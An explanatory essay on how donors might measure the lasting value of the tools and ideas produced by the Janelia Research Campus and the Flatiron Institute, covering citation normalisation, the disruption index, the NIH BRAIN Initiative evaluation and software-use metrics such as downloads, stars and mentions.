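# How to Measure the Lasting Tools and Ideas of Donor-Funded Research Campuses

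## Janelia, Flatiron and what there is to measure

The Janelia Research Campus and the Flatiron Institute are research centres in the United States whose donors employ the scientists directly. Janelia, in Ashburn, Virginia, belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research. Flatiron, in New York City, is a division of the Simons Foundation, founded in 1994 by Jim Simons, a mathematician who made his fortune in finance, and his wife Marilyn. Both donors make grants to university scientists, as most funders do, but at these centres they also house the researchers and give away much of what the researchers make. This raises the awkward question of how the donors would know whether their money had done any good.

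Janelia opened in October 2006. Its facility cost $500 million, according to Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up*. Its founders had studied Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, according to HHMI's *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011). They wanted small groups whose leaders still did experiments, and they capped each group at six members, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. By its tenth year the campus had more than 50 laboratories, its founding director, Gerald Rubin, wrote in *Janelia at 10*. An undated Janelia flyer lists a staff of about 600 and an annual operating budget of $130 million.

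A good deal of that budget pays for tools that other biologists will use. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019), by Rubin and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, lists new microscopes, fluorescent dyes, a family of proteins called GCaMP that glow when a nerve cell fires, and fruit-fly stocks in which a researcher can switch on a gene in chosen cells only. Janelia's "project teams" turn working prototypes into tools that outside researchers can rely on. Rubin and O'Shea think this work is rare in universities because careers and grants there do not reward it.

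Flatiron makes scientific software. It grew out of a data-analysis centre for biology that the Simons Foundation started in 2013, and it expanded and took its present name in 2016. The Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute* (2020) justifies the institute on the grounds that tools for analysing large datasets take years of sustained work from people who know both programming and data analysis, and that universities are badly set up to provide the time or the people. The plan in 2016 was for up to 250 scientists and programmers. Banks's *Dedicated to computation* reported an annual budget of $80 million when the institute was new. Flatiron's software simulates the evolution of stars, models proteins, and picks out the activity of single nerve cells in microscope films. A neuroscientist might well film a mouse brain with a Janelia sensor and analyse the film with Flatiron code.

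### No panel and no price

Janelia and Flatiron both fund their scientists internally. In *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data* (2016), the Simons Foundation called Flatiron the first centre of its kind with wholly private support. Janelia's *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards* policy, last reviewed in August 2025, bars researchers from applying for or accepting grants from governments or other non-profits, and from being named even as unpaid collaborators on someone else's application to a government agency. HHMI takes no grants from companies either. An exception is possible for institutional grants of at least $1 million from another non-profit for a large team project or a shared facility.

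The rule frees people from writing proposals, but it also removes a source of information. To keep a laboratory going, a university biologist must apply every few years to a funder such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where outside scientists rank the proposal against its rivals. These rankings are noisy, but a run of poor ones can close the laboratory. Nobody ranks Janelia's laboratories against the rest of the field in this way. Rubin told HHMI in 2011 that the number of papers published and grants received "carry little weight or are irrelevant" there.

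Janelia's scientists still get some outside review. Postdoctoral researchers there may compete for certain outside fellowships, although HHMI pays the winners in place of the sponsor. Scientists who are about to leave may apply for a grant through their next employer. But each review covers only one person, so a donor can't add them up into a judgement on the campus.

Grant decisions are an unreliable measure of a research tool's value. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist who now works at Harvard, gave up tenure to join Janelia at its start. Scientists around the world use his group's software to compare DNA and protein sequences. In 2025 the NIH terminated his grant and, as he recalls, wrote that the work was of "absolutely no value to the US taxpayer", according to Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). The termination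 came amid cuts that affected thousands of researchers, so it is poor evidence about the software.

Sales are a poor measure of the value of much of what these campuses produce. Before Flatiron's dedication, the foundation said in *Governor Cuomo to Keynote Dedication of New Flatiron Institute September 6* that Flatiron's methods and algorithms would be free to the whole scientific community. By 2019, companies were selling or preparing to sell four of Janelia's microscopes, but much else leaves the campus as building plans, research licences and reagent samples, and revenue from these would be a poor guide to their worth. The time people spend learning a free program is some evidence that they value it, but download counts don't distinguish a user who would pay $10,000 to keep the program from one who would hardly notice its loss.

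Janelia most often needs a measure when it decides whether to keep a scientist. It now appoints group leaders, who head its laboratories, for up to ten years with a review at five, and pays for two staff scientists in each group before the review and four after it. The reviewers therefore have five years of work to judge. Rubin thought five years was too short to judge the campus itself by its science. In 2011 he said the right measure at five years was whether Janelia had attracted the right scientists, and the long-term measure was "the impact of the science that comes out". In 2019 he and O'Shea still expected to wait another decade before the importance of Janelia's tools became clear.

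Closing a whole programme is harder. In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea proposed giving every research area a fixed term of 15 years, arguing that nobody can recognise in real time when Janelia's involvement stops being worthwhile. A donor adopts a fixed term when it doesn't trust any measure to show when a programme should close. Rubin and O'Shea had also noticed that, unless managers pushed back, the campus drifted towards maintaining successful programmes and documenting individual achievement.

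In June 2026 Janelia announced a large project on *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish whose whole brain researchers can watch at work. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that the campus was also shutting two programmes and phasing out work on rodents, and that some scientists who must close their laboratories felt betrayed, despite three years' notice and transitional support. Leaders expect the number of people working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. Rubin called the project "a big, risky bet" in Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). The fish has too short a record for past performance to have settled the choice, since biologists identified the species that neuroscientists favour only in 2021.

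A donor considering another campus has to make the broadest comparison, between the campus and everything else the money could buy. HHMI had to make it in 2001, when the alternative to Janelia was to support more scientists at universities. The same problem would face anyone who set up a similar institute for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably act as their developers or users intend. The problem would be harder there because experts in the field disagree about what counts as progress, so the donor could not simply ask them whether the institute had made any.

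### Six notions and an invented program

"Impact", the word that Rubin used, covers several different things. It helps to take them apart.

| Notion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Output | What an institute releases: papers, software, reagents, instruments, datasets |
| Use | Other people working with an output, whether or not they cite it |
| Influence | A change in what other researchers do or believe because of an output |
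| Attribution | The division of credit for a result among the people and institutions that contributed to it |
| Counterfactual difference | The gap between what happened and what would have happened if the institute had not existed, or if the donor had spent the money otherwise |
| Durability | How long people go on using a tool or an idea, directly or inside its successors |

Only output is easy to observe. Evaluators estimate the rest with proxies, such as download counts for use. But an institute can do well on any one line of the table and badly on the next.

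In an invented example, an institute writes a free program that outlines the cells in a microscope image and measures their size. In four years the team releases twenty versions, a manual and two papers. Biologists find the program painful to install, give up, and go back to tracing cells by hand. The team's output is large, but almost nobody uses the program.

Now suppose the program is easy to install and a thousand laboratories adopt it, but all of them previously paid for a commercial program that drew the same outlines. Use is high, but the program has almost no influence on their science, because the biologists save a licence fee but run the same experiments and reach the same conclusions as before. If they had been tracing by hand, the program might have influenced their science by giving each laboratory 100 hours a year for experiments it had no time for. The program can also have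 influence without being used, if a rival programmer reads one of the two papers and rebuilds the method from scratch.

Even if the program is accepted as influential, it may be unclear how much credit the institute deserves. The outlining method might have come from a university mathematician, while students in six laboratories traced the thousands of cells used to tune it and the institute wrote the code. There is no agreed formula for the institute's share. Real cases are just as complicated. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Software* catalogue includes a fast program for drawing maps of high-dimensional data that a Flatiron researcher wrote with collaborators at Yale. It also includes Rosetta, a protein-modelling suite more than twenty years old, to which Flatiron's scientists have added new chemical building blocks. The institute opened in 2016, so it can't claim credit for Rosetta's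 first decade. At Janelia, credit is also a concern for individual scientists. Rubin and O'Shea worried that those who will one day need jobs elsewhere might hold back from joint work, because the outside world assigns credit by position in the author list.

The credit an institute deserves is easily confused with the difference it made. Suppose the institute deserves all the credit for the cell program, which saves the thousand laboratories 100 hours each per year, or a million hours over ten years. If a university group would have released an equally good free program six months later, and the laboratories would have adopted it just as fast, the institute's work made a difference of only 50,000 hours, a twentieth of the total it would probably claim in its annual report.

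An institute's counterfactual difference can also be larger than its share of the credit. If the mathematician's method would have sat unread in a journal for ten years without someone to write usable code, the institute may deserve only part of the credit and still have made nearly all the difference. The same may be true of the mathematician, since the program also needed the method. Counterfactual differences, unlike shares of credit, don't have to add up to one, so two funders who each report the whole difference from one joint result can both be right. Janelia's leaders frame the counterfactual question as a "deletion test" of whether anyone else would have done the work in the same time frame.

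Durability comes last because evidence for it takes the longest to appear. The cell program might make a large difference for three years, then stop working when its two maintainers leave and a new operating system breaks it. Or its downloads might fall to zero while three later programs still use its outlining method, though their users have never heard of the original. Something like the second outcome may happen to Rosetta. Flatiron's protein designers are writing a set of libraries called Masala, which they intend to eventually replace much of what Rosetta does. If they succeed, fewer people will run Rosetta, and a count of its users will fall even where its methods are still used.

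A reviewer at year five will therefore see output, some use, and perhaps early influence. The donor most wants to know about the items further down the table.

### Tools and ideas

An institute's releases can also be divided into tools and ideas. A tool is something other people operate, such as a microscope, a fly stock or a program, while an idea is something they think with, such as a theory, a notation or the recipe behind an algorithm. One rough test is to imagine that every copy vanished overnight. A program's users would have to stop work, but people who had learned an idea would still have it.

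A piece of software can combine one group's tool with another group's idea. Flatiron's catalogue includes emcee, a program that estimates which values of a model's parameters fit a set of data by sending many "walkers" on a partly random search through the possibilities. Goodman and Weare devised the search procedure, and emcee implements it in the Python programming language. Citing only one group would therefore omit the other's contribution.

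Users of ITensor, another Flatiron program, take up an idea along with the tool. Physicists use it to study large numbers of interacting quantum particles. The full description of such a system is an array of numbers far too big to store, so they approximate it with a network of many small arrays. They draw the network as a diagram in which each shape is an array and each line between two shapes is an index the two arrays share, over which the computer must sum. ITensor's designers modelled the library on these diagrams, so users write down which shapes connect and the library handles the bookkeeping. Users also get practice in thinking about quantum systems as pictures of connected shapes, a habit they would keep if they moved to other software. Flatiron's designers did not invent the notation, but their library helps spread it.

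Leslie Greengard, who leads Flatiron's centre for computational mathematics, described the centre at its launch as "a unique mix of novel mathematics and serious software development" (Simons Foundation, 2018). Tools and ideas leave different evidence of their use. A tool generates downloads, shipments and requests for help, often from people who never mention it in print. The only record of an idea's spread is the citations that authors choose to give, and they tend to stop citing an idea once it becomes common knowledge.

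## Citation counts

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another paper. Databases such as Web of Science and Scopus collect these lists, so anyone with a subscription can add up the citations to an institute's papers in an afternoon. The total is a poor measure on its own because it depends heavily on things other than the quality of the work.

Citation counts depend partly on the field and the type of paper. Biologists typically list more references than mathematicians do, and there are many more biologists, so a paper with 40 citations may be well known among mathematicians but unremarkable in cell biology. Flatiron employs both, so it could raise its total by moving money from mathematics to biology, even if none of its science improved. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, generally get more citations than reports of new research, according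 to *Characterizing the highly cited articles* (2018).

Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of scientists whom HHMI supports at universities, used a different threshold for each year. To be in the top 5 per cent of life-science papers, a paper needed 98 citations if it was published in 1980, 94 if in 1990 and 57 if in 2000. A 2000 paper with 60 citations would therefore rank higher for its year than a 1980 paper with 90.

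The usual rule of thumb, given in *Characterizing the highly cited articles*, is that about 20 per cent of papers get more than 80 per cent of citations. Times Higher Education's *One of most cited papers ever 'was just my grad school work'* reports that a stack of the first pages of every paper in Web of Science would nearly reach the summit of Kilimanjaro, and only the top metre and a half would be papers with 1,000 citations or more. An institute's total can therefore easily depend on one or two papers.

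### Correcting for field and year

The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for similar papers:

field-normalised score = c / e

A paper's score is its number of citations divided by the average number for papers of the same field and year. A mathematics paper with 12 citations where the average is 4 scores 3, as does a biology paper with 90 where the average is 30. An institute's score is the mean of its papers' scores, and a score of 1 is average.

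A single very highly cited paper can still distort the mean. If 199 of an institute's 200 papers score exactly 1, which is average, and the last one scores 201, the institute's mean is 2. Its typical paper then appears to get twice the normal attention, although it gets only the normal amount.

Evaluators get around this by counting how many papers reach the top of their field and year:

top 1 per cent share = papers in the top 1 per cent / all the institute's papers

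If an institute publishes 200 papers and 6 of them are in the most cited 1 per cent, its share is 3 per cent, three times the average. Each of those papers adds only one to the count, however many citations it has.

Luck matters with numbers this small. If every paper had an independent 1 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, an average institute with 200 papers would place six or more there about one time in 60, and four or more about one time in seven. So if two of the six papers had just missed the cut, the result would be weak evidence that the institute was better than average.

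Both measures also require someone to decide which field a paper belongs to. A paper about a new microscope might look excellent beside other optics papers and ordinary beside cell biology papers. Both also need time. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) allows every paper at least five years to collect citations and describes this as common practice. Janelia reviews its group leaders at five years, when almost none of the papers they have written there would be old enough.

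### The disruption index

Citation scores, corrected or not, don't measure what kind of difference a paper made. A paper that opened a new line of work can have the same score as one that refined an old line. In 2017, Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index to distinguish the two, based on whether papers that cite a given paper also cite the works in its reference list. If they cite only the given paper, it may have replaced its predecessors, but if they cite both, it probably built on them.

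The formula, as *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) sets it out, is:

disruption index = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

- i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The disruption index runs from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that disrupts it. If 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references, the index is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2.

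If the database has lost the paper's reference list, it cannot show which later papers cite those references, so j and k both fall to zero. All 40 papers that cite the new paper then count towards i, and the missing list gives the paper an index of 40 / 40, or 1, the highest possible score.

Missing references are common. *Dimensions* (2023), which calculated the index for a large publication database, found that 13 million papers had no recorded references, which produced a surplus of high scores. In the data behind *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), 86.7 per cent of papers from 1945 had no recorded references, against 31.4 per cent of papers from 2022. The figure was 37.1 per cent in materials science and 79.3 per cent in the arts. Differences in scores between periods or fields may therefore partly reflect the quality of the records.

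The problem has affected the prominent finding that science has become less disruptive over the decades. When *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) removed the papers whose score was exactly 1, the decline disappeared.

The index would drift even with perfect records. Authors now list more references than they used to, which gives any older paper more chances to be cited and so raises k. If k in the example rose from 60 to 360 and nothing else changed, the index would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this alone can push scores towards zero over time.

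Researchers have proposed many variants to repair the disruption index, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several are equally easy to defend and may give different answers. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, reviewed this literature and found that some variants agree better with other evidence than the original does, but concluded that the indices need more validation before anyone uses them to evaluate research. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the whole approach because it ignores the many social reasons authors have for citing one paper over another. For example, an author may drop an older reference to save space, without thinking that the newer paper has replaced it. A donor who wants to know whether a campus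 has opened new directions would do better to ask people in the field.

### Methods papers at the top of the lists

Janelia and Flatiron make tools, so it matters whether papers that describe tools get more citations than other papers. Methods and software dominated *Nature*'s 2014 list of the 100 most cited papers, as Gizmodo reported. A 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring the amount of protein in a solution came first, with more than 305,000 citations. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA had 5,207 and missed the list. I doubt that any biologist would consider the protein test nearly 60 times as important.

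 Part of the gap arises because authors no longer bother to cite the double helix.

Methods papers have long led lists of the most cited papers. Pendlebury, in *The 4 Most Cited Papers*, found them at the top for 1955 to 1987, with Lowry again first. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) also found many methodological works at the top of Google Scholar, although 62 per cent of its most cited 1 per cent were books. In 2025 *Nature* listed the most cited papers published since 2000, and the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* describes some of the top 25. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, ranked seventh, and a 2012 paper on recognising images with neural networks ranked eighth. Both gave other researchers a method to build on. The list also includes a review article on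 deep learning and guidelines for reporting reviews of medical evidence.

The picture changes with the choice of journals. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) drew on 12 leading journals, none of which specialises in methods. Its lists include some tools, such as the Neuropixels 2.0 recording probe, but also many findings about pain, faces and the structure of ion channels. (The Simons Foundation supports The Transmitter, which is editorially independent, and a foundation analyst built the dataset.)

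Below the extreme top, the citation advantage of methods papers is much harder to find. Krauss and colleagues trained a program to recognise methods papers from their titles and abstracts, and ran it on more than 3 million papers published between 1980 and 2019. They sampled five levels of citation, from the top 1 per cent for a field and year to the bottom 1 per cent. Methods papers made up 30 to 40 per cent at every level in Web of Science, according to their shorter account, *The rise of methods-driven science* (2026). The share roughly doubled over the four decades among both little-cited and highly cited papers. The program learned from 20 journals and can misclassify papers, such as a theoretical paper that introduces a statistical model. Even so, if methods papers had a large general advantage, they should have been much scarcer at the bottom than at the top. A typical tool paper can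 therefore expect an ordinary number of citations, though a very few receive an enormous number.

One possible reason those few do so well is that people use the methods. An editor recalls in *Top 100 papers of all time* that when the journal *Nature Protocols*, which publishes laboratory instructions, was starting up, its staff looked for heavily cited methods papers. They took the citations as a sign that other people had reproduced the method and needed a protocol. The wording of citations supports the editors' guess. *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) examined the sentences that cite the 1,000 most cited biomedical papers, about 55 per cent of which were methods papers. The word "using" appeared in about 43 per cent of the sentences that cited a methods paper, against 6 per cent for the others, according to *What Do Citation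 Counts Measure?* (2019).

Authors often write "using" out of habit when they cite a paper. *The Protocol Gap* says that scientists cite outdated laboratory tests thousands of times when they may have used something quite different, and leave out equally essential methods that are sold as commercial products or have become too standard to mention. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* found that more than 90 per cent of the papers it examined in biology, neuroscience and psychiatry cited an earlier paper instead of describing a method, and that some of the cited methods may no longer match current practice. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* says that authors also cite papers to persuade reviewers, whether or not those papers influenced them.

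I think both sides are partly right.

 

A laboratory that cites Lowry has almost certainly measured protein, but it may have used a kit that only loosely resembles his test. A citation count is therefore better evidence that a task is common than that a particular tool is in use. An institute could cheaply check whether its own tool is in use by drawing 100 random papers that cite it and asking the people who wrote them what method they used.

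In computing, too, the most reused work is not always the most cited. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) ranked papers by how many research-software projects cite them. Papers on packaging and running other programs came near the top. One of these, on Bioconda, was cited by 47 projects and had 1,322 citations in the scholarly literature, a respectable count but far below those of the most cited scientific papers.

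### Totals for Janelia and Flatiron

There are few published citation figures for the two campuses. COKI's *Flatiron Institute*, a page from a project that tracks open-access publishing, lists about 3,000 publications from 2015 to 2024 and 131,000 citations as of August 2025, or about 44 citations per publication. The period starts a year before the institute took its present name, and the totals combine astrophysics, biology and mathematics without normalising for field or year.

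If Flatiron were an average institute, about 30 of its 3,000 papers would be among the 1 per cent most cited in their field and year. The real number could be 10 or 150, and the total of 131,000 citations is consistent with either.

Janelia counted 1,050 publications by its tenth anniversary in 2016, and gave no total for citations. Flatiron has published nearly three times as many papers over a similar span, but this is very weak evidence of which donor got more for the money, because the fields differ and so does the amount of work that goes into a paper. A Janelia team might spend years on a microscope and publish one paper about it.

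### The BRAIN Initiative's ten-year evaluation

A government programme in Janelia's field has published a much fuller set of figures. The US BRAIN Initiative began in 2014 to develop new ways of studying the brain. Its Circuits Program spent about $1 billion over ten years on research into how networks of nerve cells produce behaviour. Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Circuits Program in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*. They work at the NIH, and several of them helped to run the programme.

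Bader and colleagues mainly used the Relative Citation Ratio, a field-normalised score that doesn't require assigning each paper to a field. It compares a paper with the papers that are often cited alongside it, so a microscope paper cited by biologists is compared with biology papers. They treat 1.0 as the median for a paper's topic and year. They also counted papers and citations per grant and per $1 million, and measured media attention and the popularity of software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

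The programme's grant types had median ratios between 1.2 and 2.6, and Bader and colleagues concluded that all of them had "impressive impacts". The journal eLife, which publishes its reviews alongside its papers, called the evidence "incomplete" because there was no comparison group of funded grants. One reviewer explained that work that wins a grant is likely to be better than the average work in its field, so any competitive programme might beat the field's median. In 2023, about 21 per cent of applications for NIH research project grants succeeded. The reviewer guessed that this "grant review" effect did not explain the results, but wanted it tested.

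In the final version, Bader and colleagues added 127 standard NIH neuroscience grants for projects that scientists propose themselves. Those grants had produced 2,095 papers. The figures below are medians.

| Type of grant | Papers per grant | Citations per grant | Relative Citation Ratio per paper | Citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN: large teams | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 195 |
| BRAIN: exploratory teams | 9 | 132 | 1.5 | 38 |
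| BRAIN: small projects | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 14 |
| BRAIN: exploratory small projects | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| BRAIN: research in humans | 6 | 73 | 1.9 | 21 |
| BRAIN: exploratory research in humans | 11 | 212 | 2.5 | 62 |
| BRAIN: theories, models and methods | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Ordinary NIH grants | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 117 |

Every type of BRAIN grant had a higher median ratio than the ordinary grants, so the reviewer's worry does not explain the whole result. But only two types had more citations per grant than the ordinary grants, and only the large teams had more citations per dollar. Some of the shortfall is probably because many BRAIN grants were still running when the data ended in 2023, so their papers had had little time to collect citations.

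The large teams' figure of 195 citations per $1 million is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the evaluation. The 22 team grants cost $280.7 million, or about $12.8 million each. A grant of that size with 669 citations would have about 52 citations per $1 million. Medians don't have to multiply out exactly, but the gap is nearly fourfold. If 52 is closer to the true figure, the ordinary grants did better per dollar than every type of BRAIN grant. The table supports Bader and colleagues' claim that the research was "high-impact" better than their claim that it was "fiscally efficient".

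The reviewers were satisfied with the additions, and eLife labels the evidence in the final version "convincing". One reviewer had also doubted whether the Relative Citation Ratio was useful at all, and Bader and colleagues defended it because it corrects for year and topic. But the new comparison group still has weaknesses. The ordinary grants came from a pool that includes work on diseases and on single cells, which the Circuits Program did not fund as such. Bader and colleagues also did not match the two groups of scientists on their earlier records, whereas Azoulay and colleagues did when they compared HHMI's scientists with NIH grantees. If the BRAIN Initiative attracted people who were already writing highly cited papers, its ratios would be high even if the programme had changed nothing.

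The evaluation also checked whether a team went on to win another grant, a measure Janelia and Flatiron can't copy. Of the 17 exploratory team grants from 2014 and 2015, 59 per cent led to a larger team grant after a new round of peer review. Janelia could, however, copy the citation comparison. The NIH publishes the Relative Citation Ratio for papers in its biomedical database, so someone could compare Janelia's papers with those from ordinary neuroscience grants. This would work less well for Flatiron, because most astrophysics and mathematics papers are outside that database.

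The table's row for theories, models and methods is the most relevant to a campus that makes tools. These grants, which totaled $65 million, paid for computational tools that other neuroscientists could use, and they had the lowest median ratio of any BRAIN type. Bader and colleagues warn that a tool built in a one-off project may be used heavily without being cited broadly.

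## Software: citations, downloads and dependencies

Besides citations, software use can be measured through server logs of downloads, records on code-sharing sites of which programs build on which, and automatic reports sent each time someone runs a program. Katz (2015), in *Software metrics*, ranked downloads as the easiest measure to collect and the least valuable. He considered citations to the papers that cite the program the most valuable and the hardest to collect. In general, a measure is more valuable the more closely it is tied to research completed with the program's help.

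### Downloads

Python programmers get much of their software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public server that logs its downloads. The site PyPI Stats publishes the counts, with notes on their faults. Some organisations keep their own copy of the whole index, called a mirror, for security. A mirror automatically fetches every new version of every package, which inflates the count for a package that hardly anyone uses. People inside the organisation then install from the mirror, and PyPI doesn't record those installs, which lowers the count for a popular package.

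PyPI Stats excludes downloads by four known mirroring programs from its main figures. It can't exclude those made by automated builds, in which a server reinstalls all the packages a project needs, often every time a programmer changes the code. It also leaves out downloads through conda, another common source of scientific Python software. Until 26 July 2018, a fault in the logging service lost so many records that the totals were about ten times too low, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. A donor who plotted the downloads of a program released in 2017 would therefore see a jump in the summer of 2018 caused by the end of that fault.

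*Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* (Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) reports oddities in the download figures for Bioconductor, a collection where biologists who use the R language get many of their packages. Every package gets some downloads, even if nobody supports it any more, and 250 in a package's first year is close to this background level. A badly written script can download one package thousands of times. The download rate of affy, a package for analysing microarrays, was twice as high in 2021 as in 2011, although newer methods of measuring gene activity have largely replaced microarrays. One possible reason is that administrators still install affy on new servers from old lists.

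James Howison, who studies scientific software at the University of Texas at Austin, has tried to estimate a program's number of users from its download curve. Willis (2016) reported on his method in *Measuring the scientific-software community*. Downloads jump when a new version comes out, then fall back to a fairly flat level. Howison argues that the jump comes mostly from existing users, who download the new version soon after its release and then have no reason to download it again. He attributes the flat level mostly to newcomers, many of whom will try the program once and drop it. The number of active users is therefore roughly the number of downloads during the jump, minus the downloads that would have happened without a new release.

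Suppose a program gets 900 downloads in the ten days after a release and then settles at 20 a day. About 200 of the 900 would have happened without the release, so the program has about 700 active installations. With four such releases a year, it will have about 10,100 downloads a year, more than fourteen times the number of installations.

The method needs download figures at least hourly. Howison got them from SourceForge, an older code-sharing site, but GitHub, which most projects now use, did not provide them. The method also misses users who don't update. A reader of Willis's article objected that people who depend on a program often put off updating it because they can't risk the new version breaking something. Subtracting the flat level should remove downloads by build servers that run every day, but not those by mirrors, which fetch a new version as soon as it appears.

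Even a correct count of installations can differ greatly from the number of users. A hospital installs EMERSE, a program for searching medical records, once and then gives its researchers accounts, so its download count will always be small compared with that of a program people install on their own laptops.

### Stars, questions and runs

GitHub stars are probably the weakest evidence of scientific use that a software project can offer, though the star count is the most visible number on its front page. Anyone with an account can star a project with one click, without ever having run the program. Many developers ask for stars, including those of the Flatiron library FINUFFT in *Dependent packages, wrappers, users, and citations*, and some sellers offer them in bulk. The *Practitioner Guide* from CHAOSS, a group that develops measures for open-source projects, accepts stars as a proxy for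 popularity.

A request for help is better evidence. Howison, Deelman and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the scientific software ecosystem and its impact*, drew on 35 interviews and several years of workshops with people who make and use scientific software in the United States. They reason that somebody who bothers to write to the developers sincerely wants to use the program. The messages also show who the users are and what they are trying to do. But a bad manual generates questions too, and a library that runs unnoticed inside other programs may generate almost none.

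Some developers count how often their software is run. GridFTP moves large files between computers, and its servers send the developers a short message after each transfer unless the user has switched this off. GLIMMPSE is a website that calculates how many subjects a study needs. Its calculate button becomes active only when the user has filled in everything correctly, and its developers counted presses of that button for a year from April 2024, as they explain in *Power and sample size for reversible linear mixed models*. They decided against counting downloads because people use GLIMMPSE through a web browser. A press shows that somebody wanted an answer about a particular study, but not whether they went on to do the study.

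Scientists may object to this kind of counting because it could reveal their work to competitors. In structural biology, a laboratory may spend months finding out that a problem is probably solvable, and competitors can infer this just from learning which molecule it is working on. But such worries can be more abstract than real. Howison and colleagues describe a survey about Globus, a system for sharing computing resources, in which people expressed broad concerns about privacy. The actual users didn't mind revealing their own use, and some asked to appear in illustrations of where people used it.

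Supercomputing centres can measure some software use directly, because they own the machines and can set conditions for using them. The Texas Advanced Computing Center records which libraries its users' jobs call on, which helps its staff decide which to maintain first. A donor like the Simons Foundation could ask several such centres how often their users run the libraries it has funded. These counts would miss use on laptops, but automated downloads would not inflate them.

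### Citations and mentions

A citation connects a program to a finished paper, whereas a run on a supercomputer may never lead to one. But many users don't cite the software they use. One frustrated developer told Howison and colleagues that he believed the citation counts he reported to his funders represented "less than 10%" of the people who used his software for science. This was a guess, and he had an interest in the figure being low. Even if he was right, multiplying every program's citations by ten wouldn't correct the counts, because the share of users who cite varies from program to program.

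Afiaz and colleagues give several reasons why software citation varies. Researchers forget to cite a tool they used early in a project, such as one for finding suitable patients, or one they used only to make figures. They may cite a package but not the platform that distributed it. Some name the program in a figure legend but leave it out of the reference list.

Counting mentions in the text catches more of these users, but the mentions often lack detail. Howison and Julia Bullard checked 90 biology articles by hand and found that only 27 per cent of software mentions gave the version and 17 per cent gave a web address. In a larger hand-made collection, covering 4,971 articles in biomedicine and economics, 28 per cent of mentions gave a version number. According to Willis, Howison told an audience about one paper that described its software only as "software written in the Java language".

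Nobody can read millions of papers by hand, so researchers have trained programs to find mentions of software. One result is SoftwareKG-PMC, a database of mentions in the free biomedical archive PubMed Central. These programs must recognise misspellings, abbreviations and different names for the same tool, as Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research*, an earlier version of their paper. The programs must also distinguish between tools that share a name. For instance, DANA is a cancer-research program for analysing small RNA molecules, but other programs have the same name. Some papers also mention a program only to say that it exists.

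Missed papers and wrongly included ones can cancel out, making a count look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 papers mention a program, and text-mining software finds 800 of them but also reports 200 that don't mention it. The total is correct, although a fifth of the real papers are missing and a fifth of the reported ones are wrong. The share of wrong reports could be much larger for a tool with a common name, so an average error rate for the whole database is a poor guide to any one tool. As with citations, an institute should check a sample before quoting the total.

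Afiaz and colleagues used this database to look for features of software associated with more mentions. They inspected 44 tools, most of them funded by the US National Cancer Institute's Informatics Technology for Cancer Research (ITCR) programme. Tools had more mentions if they had a Twitter account, fuller documentation, a clear way to contact the developers, or badges showing that someone had recently tested the code. Afiaz and colleagues suggest that supporting such work could increase the use of existing tools.

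The evidence for this advice is weak. A tool's age explained more of the variation in mentions than anything else, and after adjusting for age, only extensive feedback channels still had a statistically significant link with mentions. Even that link could exist because developers with many users have more reason to set up a forum.

### What cancer-software developers track

Afiaz and colleagues surveyed 48 participants in the ITCR programme. When asked why they would want to evaluate a tool, 11 mentioned finding out how much people used it, eight learning what users need, and eight collecting evidence for grant reports and applications.

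The main obstacles to evaluating software were lack of time (reported by 68 per cent) and lack of money (57 per cent), followed by privacy concerns (38 per cent), technical problems (32 per cent) and not knowing which methods to use (27 per cent). Some of the 48 participants probably skipped the question, because no whole number of people out of 48 comes to 57 per cent. Of those who did evaluate their software, 73 per cent said it had given them ideas for development, and 54 per cent said it had helped to justify funding.

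Afiaz and colleagues track unique downloads, new and returning users, downloads of each version, and the share of runs that finish without a crash, among other measures, for their own tools. The survey also asked developers what they would like to measure but couldn't. Their answers included what users do with the results, which collaborations the tool had supported, how many commercial products use it, and what fraction of its supposed users really use it. These are much closer to what a donor wants to know than any of the measures listed above.

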